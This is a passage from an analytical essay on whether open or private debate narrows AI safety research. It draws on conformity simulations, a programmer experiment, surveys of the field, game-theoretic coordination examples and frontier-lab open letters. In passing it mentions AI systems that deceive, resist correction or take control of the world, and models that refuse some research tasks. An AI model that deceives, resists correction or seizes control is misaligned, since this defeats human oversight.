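A k of 0.1 is quite a strong pressure to conform. If four of a scientist's five neighbours use the worse option, it gets a bonus of 0.3 and the better one gets a penalty of 0.3. She will then switch to the better option only if she thinks its success rate is more than 60 percentage points higher, when the real difference is 5. Most researchers probably care more about the truth than this, so it would be a mistake to read the 55 percent as a prediction. But Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity did harm under almost all of their settings, and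 that the harm increased with more options. When k was 0.5 and there were five options, only one of which was better than the rest, the scientists found it 19 percent of the time, compared with more than 88 percent without conformity.

In these simulations, scientists often acted against their own beliefs. When k was 1, all ten made the same choice 99 percent of the time, but they all privately agreed with it in only about 16 percent of cases. The experts who, according to Leahy and Alfour, privately want to stop AGI development but publicly back something milder could be doing the same. A historical example is Charles Maitland, a Scottish surgeon who had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey and knew that the treatment worked, but was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues back in England.

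Conformity did less damage when the better option was much better, partly because people then had more to lose by choosing wrongly. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that false beliefs survive more easily when they do the believer little harm in the short run, citing climate change as an example. Views about which government would handle AGI best are similar, because someone who is wrong may not suffer for years, if ever, but may feel the consequences of disagreeing with close colleagues the same week.

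When the researchers formed two tightly connected groups with a single link between them, the groups often settled permanently on different options. The person in the mistaken group who had the outside link learned which option was better but kept conforming, so the rest of her group never saw evidence for it. The same could easily happen at a company where an employee reads the company's critics but does not repeat their arguments at work.

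Conformity is not always harmful. In another model from 2010, Zollman assumed that people each receive one piece of private information at the start and can share only their opinions. Adopting the majority opinion among their neighbours often makes them more accurate, because it combines several people's information. Weatherall and O'Connor replied that people who can share their evidence directly have much less need to conform. The argument for following the majority is therefore strongest where people cannot share their evidence, perhaps because it is confidential.

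### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, a doctor can count how many patients recover. It is harder to tell whether a theory is good, and Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated scientists with this problem. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network, used to explain data from an artificial world. The scientists exchanged data and copied parts of one another's theories, and in some simulations they strongly preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful. They could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected. Because Louis and Dubova had built the world, they could also measure how well each theory really described it.

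Across 2,301 simulations, the scientists overestimated their own theories, even when they did not copy from anyone. The gap between apparent and real quality grew as the world became more complex. A stronger preference for successful theories made theories look better on average but slightly reduced their real average quality (correlation −0.05). It had much larger effects at the extremes, improving the worst theories (0.36) and making the best ones worse (−0.57). Scientists in the same community also came to make much more similar predictions.

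Copying success therefore eliminated bad theories but also prevented some excellent ones. Whether this helps overall depends on the problem. Losing variety does a lot of harm if one good method of controlling advanced AI would be enough and others could then adopt it, because the quality of the best idea matters most. But if one terrible plan could cause a catastrophe, getting rid of the worst ideas may be worth losing some brilliant ones. Strategic debate involves both kinds of problem, so the results do not establish a single best level of copying.

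Louis and Dubova also used an optimiser to search for the social habits that made theories look most successful. The search produced communities with a strong preference for copying success and the most flexible theories available, which could fit random noise in the data. Compared with communities given randomly chosen settings, these were at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for real success.

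This is probably the simulation closest to strategic debate, where a risk model can explain everything that has happened so far and still be wrong about more capable systems. But its scientists were neural networks with one theory each, and all those in a given simulation followed the same social habits. Louis and Dubova acknowledged that the results may apply little to real science, because the effect of copying depends on the structure of the world and on how well people can theorize about it, and nobody knows either precisely.

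### An experiment with 733 programmers

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested openness on 733 programmers who were trying to solve a real problem from Harvard Medical School. The programmers, recruited through the programming contest website TopCoder, had two weeks to write a fast and accurate algorithm for labelling genetic sequences. Each time they submitted code, an automatic test scored it.

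Boudreau and Lakhani divided participants at random into three groups of nearly equal size and skill. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but not their code. In the open group, anyone could read and reuse all submitted code immediately. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. In the open group, half of this money went to people whose code the winners said they had used.

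| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Three experts identified ten basic techniques in the code and counted each combination as a separate approach. The open group tried about 30 percent fewer approaches than the closed group, and its submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. Members of the open group read one another's code constantly, and their scores tended to rise together. Every submission they made used an approach whose best score anywhere in the experiment was above the median.

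Openness reduced variety and produced by far the best solution, but the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed group.

Lower effort, rather than copying, may explain some of the lost variety. People in the open group submitted less code, and those who answered a survey reported working about 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. Perhaps they saw less point in doing work that others could use for free. With fewer attempts, they would probably have tried fewer approaches even if they had worked alone. They tried more approaches per submission than the closed group (about one for every five submissions, compared with one for every twelve). Boudreau and Lakhani accepted that lower effort probably played some part, but thought the concentration of submissions pointed to copying as well.

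The experiment also had only one group for each set of rules, so an unusually good early idea in the open group could have affected everyone in it. Boudreau and Lakhani warned that the open group's better performance does not generalise to other settings. They were more confident that early sharing makes it easier to build on other people's work but weakens incentives and narrows the search.

The biggest difference from strategic debate is that the programmers' code was scored automatically. Programmers who copied the leader's code got code that worked better, and they knew within moments whether a change had improved it. Openness helped the group concentrate on good approaches because everyone could tell which ones were good. Strategists get no such score when they adopt a popular plan for slowing AI development, so they could concentrate just as quickly on a bad plan.

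The mixed group kept nearly as much variety as the closed one and had a better top score and the highest median. This might mean people should work separately first and share afterwards, but one group is not enough to show it.

In a study of real science, *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse*, Li, Wu and Evans (2020) mapped collaborations and ideas in physics and also found a narrower range of ideas where collaboration was dense and centralised. They found a similar pattern across modern science and scholarship. They did not try to establish which caused the other, and the narrower range may have come first, because researchers who already share an interest are more likely to work together.

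Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people made estimates and could see other people's. The estimates converged in all the networks, but they moved towards the truth in decentralised networks and tended to move away from it in centralised ones. This suggests that a group can talk freely without losing accuracy, as long as a few people do not have too much influence.

### When the world gives little feedback

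In Zollman's model, researchers run thousands of trials and learn the result of each one. This fits strategic debate poorly, because nobody can try an international agreement on AGI thousands of times. If strategists get almost no new results, limiting communication between them will not give them time to find evidence for the better idea, and they will take longer to hear one another's arguments. The model is much more relevant to technical safety research, where researchers can, for example, repeatedly test two methods for catching a deceptive AI system.

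Information cascades fit better. A strategist usually has some private evidence, such as experience in government or knowledge of how a company makes decisions, and can see what respected colleagues have already concluded. If those colleagues are wrong, it may take years for events to show it. The comparison is weaker when strategists publish their reasons at length, as they often do. A cascade then requires readers to defer to the author, either by skipping the argument and looking only at the conclusion, or by reading the argument but not trusting their own judgement of it. No model can show how common this deference is among AI safety researchers, because that depends on how they actually behave.

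The wish to match others also matters, particularly where people need to plan together. Unlike a cascade, it remains even if everyone reads and understands the public evidence. Better arguments will not remove it, though Svensson's result suggests that it usually does limited harm to accuracy. Conformity is more worrying because it can hide that people disagree.

All of these problems can also arise in private discussion. If fifteen people receive a private draft and the most senior comments first, the other fourteen may defer to her just as strangers on the internet would, and fewer outsiders could break the cascade with new evidence. An evaluator who publishes a conclusion while a company redacts the evidence also creates the conditions for a cascade, because readers who follow the conclusion cannot check it. In these models, herding depends on whether people form a view before they see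 everyone else's, and whether they then share their reasons.

A group could do this in public or in private by asking people to write down their estimates and arguments before reading anyone else's, then publishing them together. The drawback is that people who have read less will repeat mistakes that others have already corrected. That may be acceptable for a difficult question that few people have studied, such as how a government would react to a secret AGI project. The method makes less sense for problems like the bug in the *AI 2027* code, which one person could find and everyone else could then check.

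## How varied AI safety research is, and what narrows it

Simulations can show how a field might become too uniform, but not whether AI safety has. How varied the field is depends partly on whether one looks at topics, people or beliefs. Where the field is narrow, open debate is only one possible cause. Researchers may also resemble each other because they had the same teachers or funders, or because new evidence persuaded them all.

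### Topics and people

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out what safety research covers. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found more by starting from 11 influential papers. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,783 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept those that were mainly about AI, gave a need for safe AI as a motive, and had lessons beyond one narrow application.

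The terms in the papers' titles and abstracts formed four clusters. The largest was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The others were about agents that learn by trial and error under safety constraints, systems that classify data reliably, and attacks designed to fool neural networks. When the papers were grouped by type of risk, the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI resisting correction. The smallest group included some papers on existential risk.

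By this measure the field is very broad, though the search terms explain some of the breadth. A paper on recognising blurred images could qualify if it presented the work as making AI safer. Much of the variety probably comes from academic specialities that have their own problems and conferences, and the debate about catastrophe has had little influence on them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, so their review cannot show whether the people who argue there have become more alike.

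A count of people comes closer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a LessWrong post, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. It assigns each technical organisation to a single category. The totals for the active organisations on its list are as follows:

| Category | Organisations | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
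| Mixed technical research | 15 | 190 |
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models) | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 |
| Theory, including the mathematics of ideal agents | 4 | 12 |
| Everything else | 20 | 98 |

These numbers are the writer's rough guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. The writer put all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, though the company also does other safety work. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Even so, theory is clearly a very small part of the field.

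*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of research agendas with about 800 links, compiled with only about two hours of work on each entry. It lists 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that might help keep a capable AI willing to accept correction. It also lists 34 papers on testing what models can do and six on testing whether they know how to make biological or chemical weapons. The last figure may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since evaluators have good reason not to publish such results.

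### Why theory shrank

Theory used to be more prominent. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that about 300 people were researching alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It criticized many of them for doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real AI models. In the 2025 count, about 2 percent of technical safety workers worked on theory. The two sources define the field differently, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

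By mid-2026, some people had the opposite worry. The LessWrong post *PSA* argued that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, and named only a few groups that were, including the Alignment Research Center, which was pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's. One researcher replied that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, counting those developing methods on current models that may also help with stronger ones. The post's two writers then conceded that their original title had been "unnecessarily provocative".

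A commenter offered an explanation for the decline. Five years earlier, many people had assumed that building AGI would require a deep theory of intelligence, and they hoped the same theory would show how to control it. Companies instead made rapid progress with more data, more computing power and trial and error, so it became hard to see where abstract theory would fit. Others in the thread disagreed about how often science begins with theory, citing general relativity and the atomic bomb.

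If this explanation is right, researchers left theory mainly because the technology developed differently than they expected. That is a good reason for a field to narrow, and it would have applied whether they discussed strategy in public or in private. The risk is that methods that work on today's models will fail on much more capable ones. One commenter pointed out that nobody can test alignment methods on a superintelligence without first building one, which might kill everyone. A dozen people is a small group to work on theory if it does turn out to be necessary.

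### What researchers believe

People who work on the same topics may have very different ideas about the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 experts about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what the field should do about it. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they record what the experts thought at that time.

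Seven of the experts at least partly accepted the best-known risk model, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control of the world. Two explicitly rejected it. One of them, Alex Turner, argued that language models usually understand what people mean, and that an AI would be more likely to take over because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1 percent chance and permanent extreme inequality, which worried her more, about 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield feared that companies would build AI into banking and law before it could reliably follow social rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions.

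They also disagreed about plans. Trying to reverse-engineer neural networks was the most popular research direction, with six in favour and two against. Three wanted to slow AI development, while three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so these numbers are minimums.

The interviewer chose people partly for their differing opinions, so the sample probably overstates how much the whole field disagreed. But nobody from MIRI was available, which left out an influential set of views. The interviewer also asked people to reason for themselves and not defer to others, which may have brought out doubts they would not usually mention.

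One conclusion was that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. Many opinions were held privately or shared only in lunchtime conversations. Here, too little public debate seems to have made researchers' views look more alike than they were.

### The dispute over a monoculture

Critics complain that AI safety grew out of the writings of a few people. On the EA Forum, one critic wrote that people in the field often seemed to think outsiders were not worth talking to until they had accepted most of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky's work. The critic worried that someone who first hears about AI safety through the idea that an AI will suddenly improve itself may keep thinking in those terms even after rejecting the idea. Researchers who all started with the same texts are more likely to make the same mistakes.

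A safety researcher replied that they had entered the field before reading *Superintelligence* and despite disliking MIRI's approach. Another commenter pointed out that many leading researchers, including Christiano, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments and accepted only parts of them. The critic suspected that few people had come to the field by another route, but based this only on impressions.

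The interviews partly support both sides. Nine of the 17 experts thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. This suggests that the arguments were very influential, but also that by 2023 plenty of senior people felt free to reject them. Four said too many people in the field did not think for themselves, and Turner complained of "hero worship".

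Even hostile critics of AI safety have trouble finding a common doctrine in the field. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer the charge that their work would destroy the world, but found that the AI safety community had no standard argument or unifying text, so they responded to Yudkowsky, whom they considered its central figure. The field seems to share a starting point more than a set of conclusions.

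Open publication helped create that starting point, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached most of their readers through a book and public posts. It also let readers find the flaws. The EA Forum critic, for example, cited a published analysis that found a confusion in the classic arguments between a sudden jump to AGI and a later jump from AGI to superintelligence.

Nate Soares described nearly the opposite problem in 2023. He argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many good researchers would not finish the work in a quarter of the time. In his view, each newcomer able to lead research tends to take a new direction. He thought that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, and that a third researcher would not speed up either one.

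Suppose five researchers have five different ideas, exactly one of which will work, and it takes one person 30 years to test an idea. If they each test their own, the group succeeds after 30 years. If they could divide the work perfectly and test one idea at a time, each test would take six years and they would succeed after 18 years on average. Soares thought this kind of teamwork was very hard, because researchers need their own intuitions to guide them and few share the same ones. He had tried several ways to get researchers to combine their efforts, and all had failed. He didn't think the researchers were doing anything wrong, but he worried that recruiting more of them would not save much time.

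One reply was that promising directions attract people. Several groups were already working on interpretability, and on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If someone has promoted an idea for years and persuaded nobody, the idea may be unproductive. The 2025 count fits this reply, with ten organisations and 122 people listed under interpretability alone. Soares could answer that popular directions may not solve the problem.

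Another commenter partly blamed the culture of LessWrong, where inventing a new framework is more fun than building on someone else's and earns more approval from readers. Academic reviewers, by contrast, usually insist that authors build on earlier work. If this is right, an open forum can make research more scattered, the opposite of herding.

### Learning from mentors

New researchers have stronger reasons to defer than established ones. MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with mentors, had about twenty times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Celia Ford's late 2025 Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its choice of mentors and trainees therefore strongly influences what the next generation of researchers will think.

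According to one account of the programme's thinking, the field fills up with naive and overconfident opinions if trainees learn nothing from experts. The programme therefore selects people who can absorb a mentor's way of thinking, which risks producing researchers who never question it. To reduce that risk, it has trainees examine their assumptions and debate with their peers. A critic thought the worry about deference to mentors was overdone, because inexperienced people who don't learn from experts tend to learn from each other.

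Ole Jorgensen, one of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that many people were deferring to others without realising it. Fear of information hazards could make this worse, because some of the best arguments for expecting danger soon may go unpublished, and people who defer to published reasoning would never see them.

### A plan that few people discussed

In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the people around her who feared AI would kill everyone had mostly dismissed or ignored the option of building it more slowly. She agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She found it odd that people would attempt to design a perfectly good superintelligence but consider it unrealistic to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

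In August of that year, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) had carried an essay on the same question by the blogger Scott Alexander. He asked listeners to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. Relations between AI companies and AI safety researchers were much like that, he thought. Grace summarised his reasons against trying to slow AI down:

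- Pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow American companies, and the most careful ones among them, so more reckless developers would get ahead.
- An agreement to prevent this would have to include the whole world, and some countries are powerful and hard to negotiate with.
- Campaigning against AI companies would betray friends who work there, and safety researchers need those friends to take safety seriously.

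Other people told her that a delay would only postpone the disaster by a few years, that regulators would not understand the technology, or that nobody could convince enough people of the danger. Some thought faster progress was safer, perhaps because researchers can do their best safety work just before dangerous systems arrive. She also suspected some motives that people were less willing to defend, such as hoping that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, or not wanting to feel like Luddites or get in the way of someone else's project.

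Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost nobody tries to clone humans, even though there is no world government to forbid it.

She also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In her simple game, two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything they have, which is 10 units each. The average results for one player are:

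| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

If p is below 45 percent, building is always better, as in an ordinary arms race. If p is above 90 percent, holding back is always better. In between, including at Grace's example of 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who can reassure each other have no reason to race. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers. She argued that people had assumed there was a race without checking what kind of game they were in.

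She argued that slowing down deserved much more thought, but did not claim to have shown that it was a good idea. She also acknowledged that she had seen only part of a large community, and that people had seriously considered some versions of the idea under other names.

"Taboo" may not be the right word. When an earlier LessWrong post argued for persuading AI researchers to stop, one reader denied that there was a taboo and said they had been discussing the idea with people for five years. Another said they felt inhibited even thinking about it. The post's author withdrew the word but still reported "weird resistance". A reader who had opposed the idea for years said the aim had been to avoid antagonising the AI industry, because its experts would be needed to convince governments of the danger.

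These accounts are consistent if people discussed slowing down in private but avoided it in public. Newcomers would then see almost no published arguments for slowing down and might conclude that experts had considered the idea and found it hopeless. Grace reported that when she argued about slowing down in person, people tended to move towards her view, which suggests that at least some of them had not thought the question through.

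Slowing down AI soon became much easier to discuss. According to the LessWrong page *Slowing Down AI*, the earlier post appeared in April 2022, Grace's in December, and Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development in April 2023. All three were popular with readers. In the interviews of 2023 and early 2024, slowing down was an ordinary subject of disagreement.

Open argument probably contributed to this change, but so did events. One expert interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* credited ChatGPT with bringing AI into the mainstream and attracting policymakers' interest. The reader who had once opposed the idea changed their mind partly because they now expected AGI around 2030 instead of 2040. More recently, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* linked growing calls for a pause to widely reported failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* now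 treats the case for restraint as strong in principle, and says the hard questions are about whether it would work in practice, especially between countries.

### Funders, companies and universities

A large share of researchers' funding comes from people with similar views. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of donors connected to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new researchers.

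Some people blame funders for the popularity of interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in reverse-engineering neural networks "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers connected with them. But the approach was also the most popular among the 17 experts, who gave technical reasons for it. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work, so a large research group could still change direction when it was no longer convinced by an approach.

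A funder can narrow a field without any public debate if applicants propose what they guess it likes. Publishing its reasons might help people challenge them, but might also help applicants tailor their proposals to them. Having more funders with different opinions would probably increase the variety of research more than either openness or secrecy would.

Companies influence research through what they let employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. He said it affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. This is only one anonymous account, but it clearly describes how closed debate could narrow research. People outside the company would not know about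 the projects that employees avoided for this reason.

It is unclear how much of the field this affects. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical workers, of whom only 90, or 15 percent, work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. Employees of these companies also matter disproportionately because some of them can study models that outsiders cannot, though others reportedly have little more access than academics.

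Many safety researchers have little contact with universities. David Krueger, an AI professor, found that those outside academia mainly gave three reasons for not publishing at mainstream conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Academics who study language complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and sometimes homes, and Ford thought this could lead them to mistake groupthink for truth.

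Commenters on the Transformer article disputed much of this. One thought most of it was a few years out of date, because training organisations now advertise well beyond effective altruism. This commenter also considered the field very varied, since it includes companies, government institutes, startups, nonprofits and universities, and doubted that academia would look better in a fair comparison. Another pointed out that most MATS trainees publish at a main conference. The second commenter also mentioned a £15 million grant programme from the UK AI Security Institute, which could fund only half the projects it wanted to, and collaboration between the *AI 2027* team and prominent critics who see AI as a normal technology.

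The rebuttals are convincing about recruitment, but variety among employers does not guarantee variety of thought if the same few donors fund many of them and their staff all know each other. The rebuttals also don't answer the complaint that safety researchers rediscover existing methods. Researchers can post their ideas on LessWrong, where anyone can read them, and still be insular, because a linguist who doesn't read the site is unlikely to point out that someone had the same idea in 1995.

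### Asking the same AI

Researchers who never speak to each other may still get their ideas from the same AI model. One safety researcher has warned on LessWrong that people in the field now use Claude or ChatGPT for everything from writing code to getting advice on theory. Tasks that the models do badly, or refuse to do, will then seem slow and difficult, and fewer people will attempt them. If a model is biased towards a certain method or interpretation, that method or interpretation may become everyone's default.

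Suppose 100 researchers each ask the same model which of two approaches looks more promising, and 60 follow its advice. If the advice is wrong, all 60 make the same mistake. This differs from an ordinary information cascade because none of the 60 needs to know what the others chose, so keeping research teams apart would not prevent it. A funder who saw 60 proposals for the same approach might also mistake them for independent judgements.

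The evidence so far is mostly about how much researchers rely on AI, with little on whether this makes their work more alike. In November 2026, METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research, which suggests heavy reliance there, though that research was not mainly about safety. The warning on LessWrong included no measurements. AI might even increase variety by helping researchers find work in unfamiliar fields, such as the older language research that interpretability newcomers have missed.

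This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could write down project ideas before consulting a model and again afterwards, and independent judges could compare how similar the two sets were. Until then, one option is to pay some people to work on problems that AI models handle badly, as the same LessWrong writer suggested.

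## Whether open discussion helps researchers and companies coordinate

Herding is harmful because people agree before they have good reason to, but some goals require agreement. A frontier company that wants to slow down may need to know that its rivals would slow down too, and it may not be able to learn this from private discussion alone.

### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People can agree without their agreement being common knowledge. Suppose ten executives at a dinner each think AI development is going too fast, but assume the other nine are happy with the pace. None of them knows that they all agree. If the host takes each one aside and reveals what the others think, they will all know that they agree, but none can be sure that the others know it. If she reads the ten opinions aloud at the table,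 everyone will also know that the others heard them, and the agreement becomes common knowledge.

The difference matters when people will act only if they expect others to act. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one developer's score in each case, where higher is better. The other's scores follow the same pattern.

| | The other slows | The other races |
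|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other developer slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and slowing 2.4. If a credible public statement raises its estimate to 80 percent, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it slows. If the other developer reasons the same way, both slow and each gets 4 instead of 2.

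Private reassurance can fail in the same situation. Suppose each developer at first thinks there is an even chance that the other is reckless and would race no matter what. Then p is at most one half, and both race. Now suppose a mutual friend tells each of them, in confidence, that the other is not reckless, so each knows that the other would like to slow down together. Each still thinks that the other suspects it of being reckless and will therefore race, so both race. An announcement to both at once would solve this.

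The announcement also has to be believable. Even a developer that intends to race has a reason to promise to slow down, because it does better if the other slows (3 instead of 2). A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt the developer, perhaps because employees would resign or outside evaluators would report it. More companies make the problem harder. If there are five developers and a single racer would spoil the outcome for those who slow, each has to be more than 2/3 sure that all four of the others will slow. If their decisions are independent, each developer needs to be a little over 90 percent confident in each of the others.

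For some payoffs, talking doesn't help. Suppose racing against a developer that slows is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would dominate the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Slowing is better only if p is more than 2, which is impossible, so a developer will race even if it is certain that the other will slow. In this prisoner's dilemma, the developers need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. If a penalty lowers both payoffs for racing by 1.5, to 3.5 and 0.5, slowing is better whenever p is above one half.

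Nobody knows which version is closer to the real situation, and the answer may differ between companies. Open debate about risk could also change the payoffs. A company that comes to believe that winning the race would probably end in disaster will value winning less, so its payoff from winning may fall from 5 to 3.

### Planning for different problems

To coordinate, researchers also have to agree on what they are trying to do. In 2019, Wei Dai found signs that two groups working on AI risk did not agree on this. A source had told him that discussions of strategy and governance were often slow to become public, and that people kept some of them private because of information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Dai then got access to a sample of the private documents.

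All the documents he saw seemed to assume that a developer could build an AGI that was both safe and competitive if it spent a reasonable amount on technical safety. On that assumption, the main task for governance was to stop developers from gaining a lead by spending too little. But technical safety researchers were discussing whether any feasible amount of spending would be enough. If not, the world would at some point have to agree to stop, limit or slow AI development or use.

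These problems call for different agreements. Suppose governments spend five years negotiating a rule that every developer must devote 20 percent of its budget to safety. If the pessimistic researchers are right, every developer could obey the rule and still build something dangerous. Inspectors would know how to check accounts, but they might be unable to tell whether somebody was secretly training a large model.

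Dai admitted that his sample was small, though he thought it was at least somewhat representative. One person who replied had the same impression of governance researchers who were not very involved in technical work, with Bostrom as an exception. Another participant disagreed with part of Dai's account but did not pursue it, because they didn't think the disagreement could be settled without discussing specific people.

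The simplest remedy suggested was to convince researchers at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute that safe, competitive AGI was impossible, and ask them to tell their governance colleagues. Dai expected this to be harder than it sounded. He knew someone who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they thought the problem, or at least the organisation's approach to it, was hopeless. Someone else had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually help, but as far as he knew they had never written this publicly. Most safety researchers did not think it was their job to collect evidence that the problem was too hard. If he persuaded a few of them to speak to governance researchers, he thought the governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers.

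Dai preferred a private forum where researchers could discuss such doubts more frankly, and a culture that expected them to do so. Another commenter described their own view as about midway between Dai's and the typical governance researcher's. They put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10 percent, and the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai wanted at about 5 percent. They wanted more people to work on that kind of cooperation, but were happy for a good share of governance researchers to keep working on less extreme and more likely solutions, which would build the researchers' credibility.

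This was one person's reading of a few documents, so we can't tell from it how common the gap was. But it shows how secrecy can hide such a gap, because people who never saw the documents could not challenge the assumptions in them. Dai noticed the gap because he could see both discussions. He described the problem publicly without publishing the documents, and a reader thanked him for revealing so little private information. A public debate would probably have exposed the disagreement sooner, but so would a private one that included both groups.

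### From a pause letter to a pacing letter

Open letters are a more direct attempt to create common knowledge. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI developers to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. That May, they did sign a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement made it widely known that company leaders took the danger seriously, but it did not commit them to any action.

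A sympathetic commenter on LessWrong complained that no new signatures to the May statement had appeared since at least the day before its launch. The commenter wrote that if the statement was meant to help people who had kept quiet about AI risk find each other, the organisers had to publish the names. Colleagues cannot learn a signer's views from a signature that only the organisers can see. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

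*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) is the letter closest to the two-developer example. In it, employees of frontier companies wrote that the leading developers believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, governments and society might need the option to buy time, they wrote, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier".

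The copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), made on the first day, has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. A copy of the letter's website from the next day showed 1,171, and the total had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it that same day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is very rough, since some of Google's signatories worked in other parts of the company. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment all signed. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was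 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That absence matters because a single company that keeps racing can undermine a slowdown.

On the first day, 267 signatories, or 24 percent, were anonymous. The list gave their employers, so readers could see that people at each company were worried, but coworkers couldn't tell which of their colleagues had signed. Some anonymous signatories may have feared consequences at work, while others may have wanted privacy.

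John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that closely matches the example. He said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

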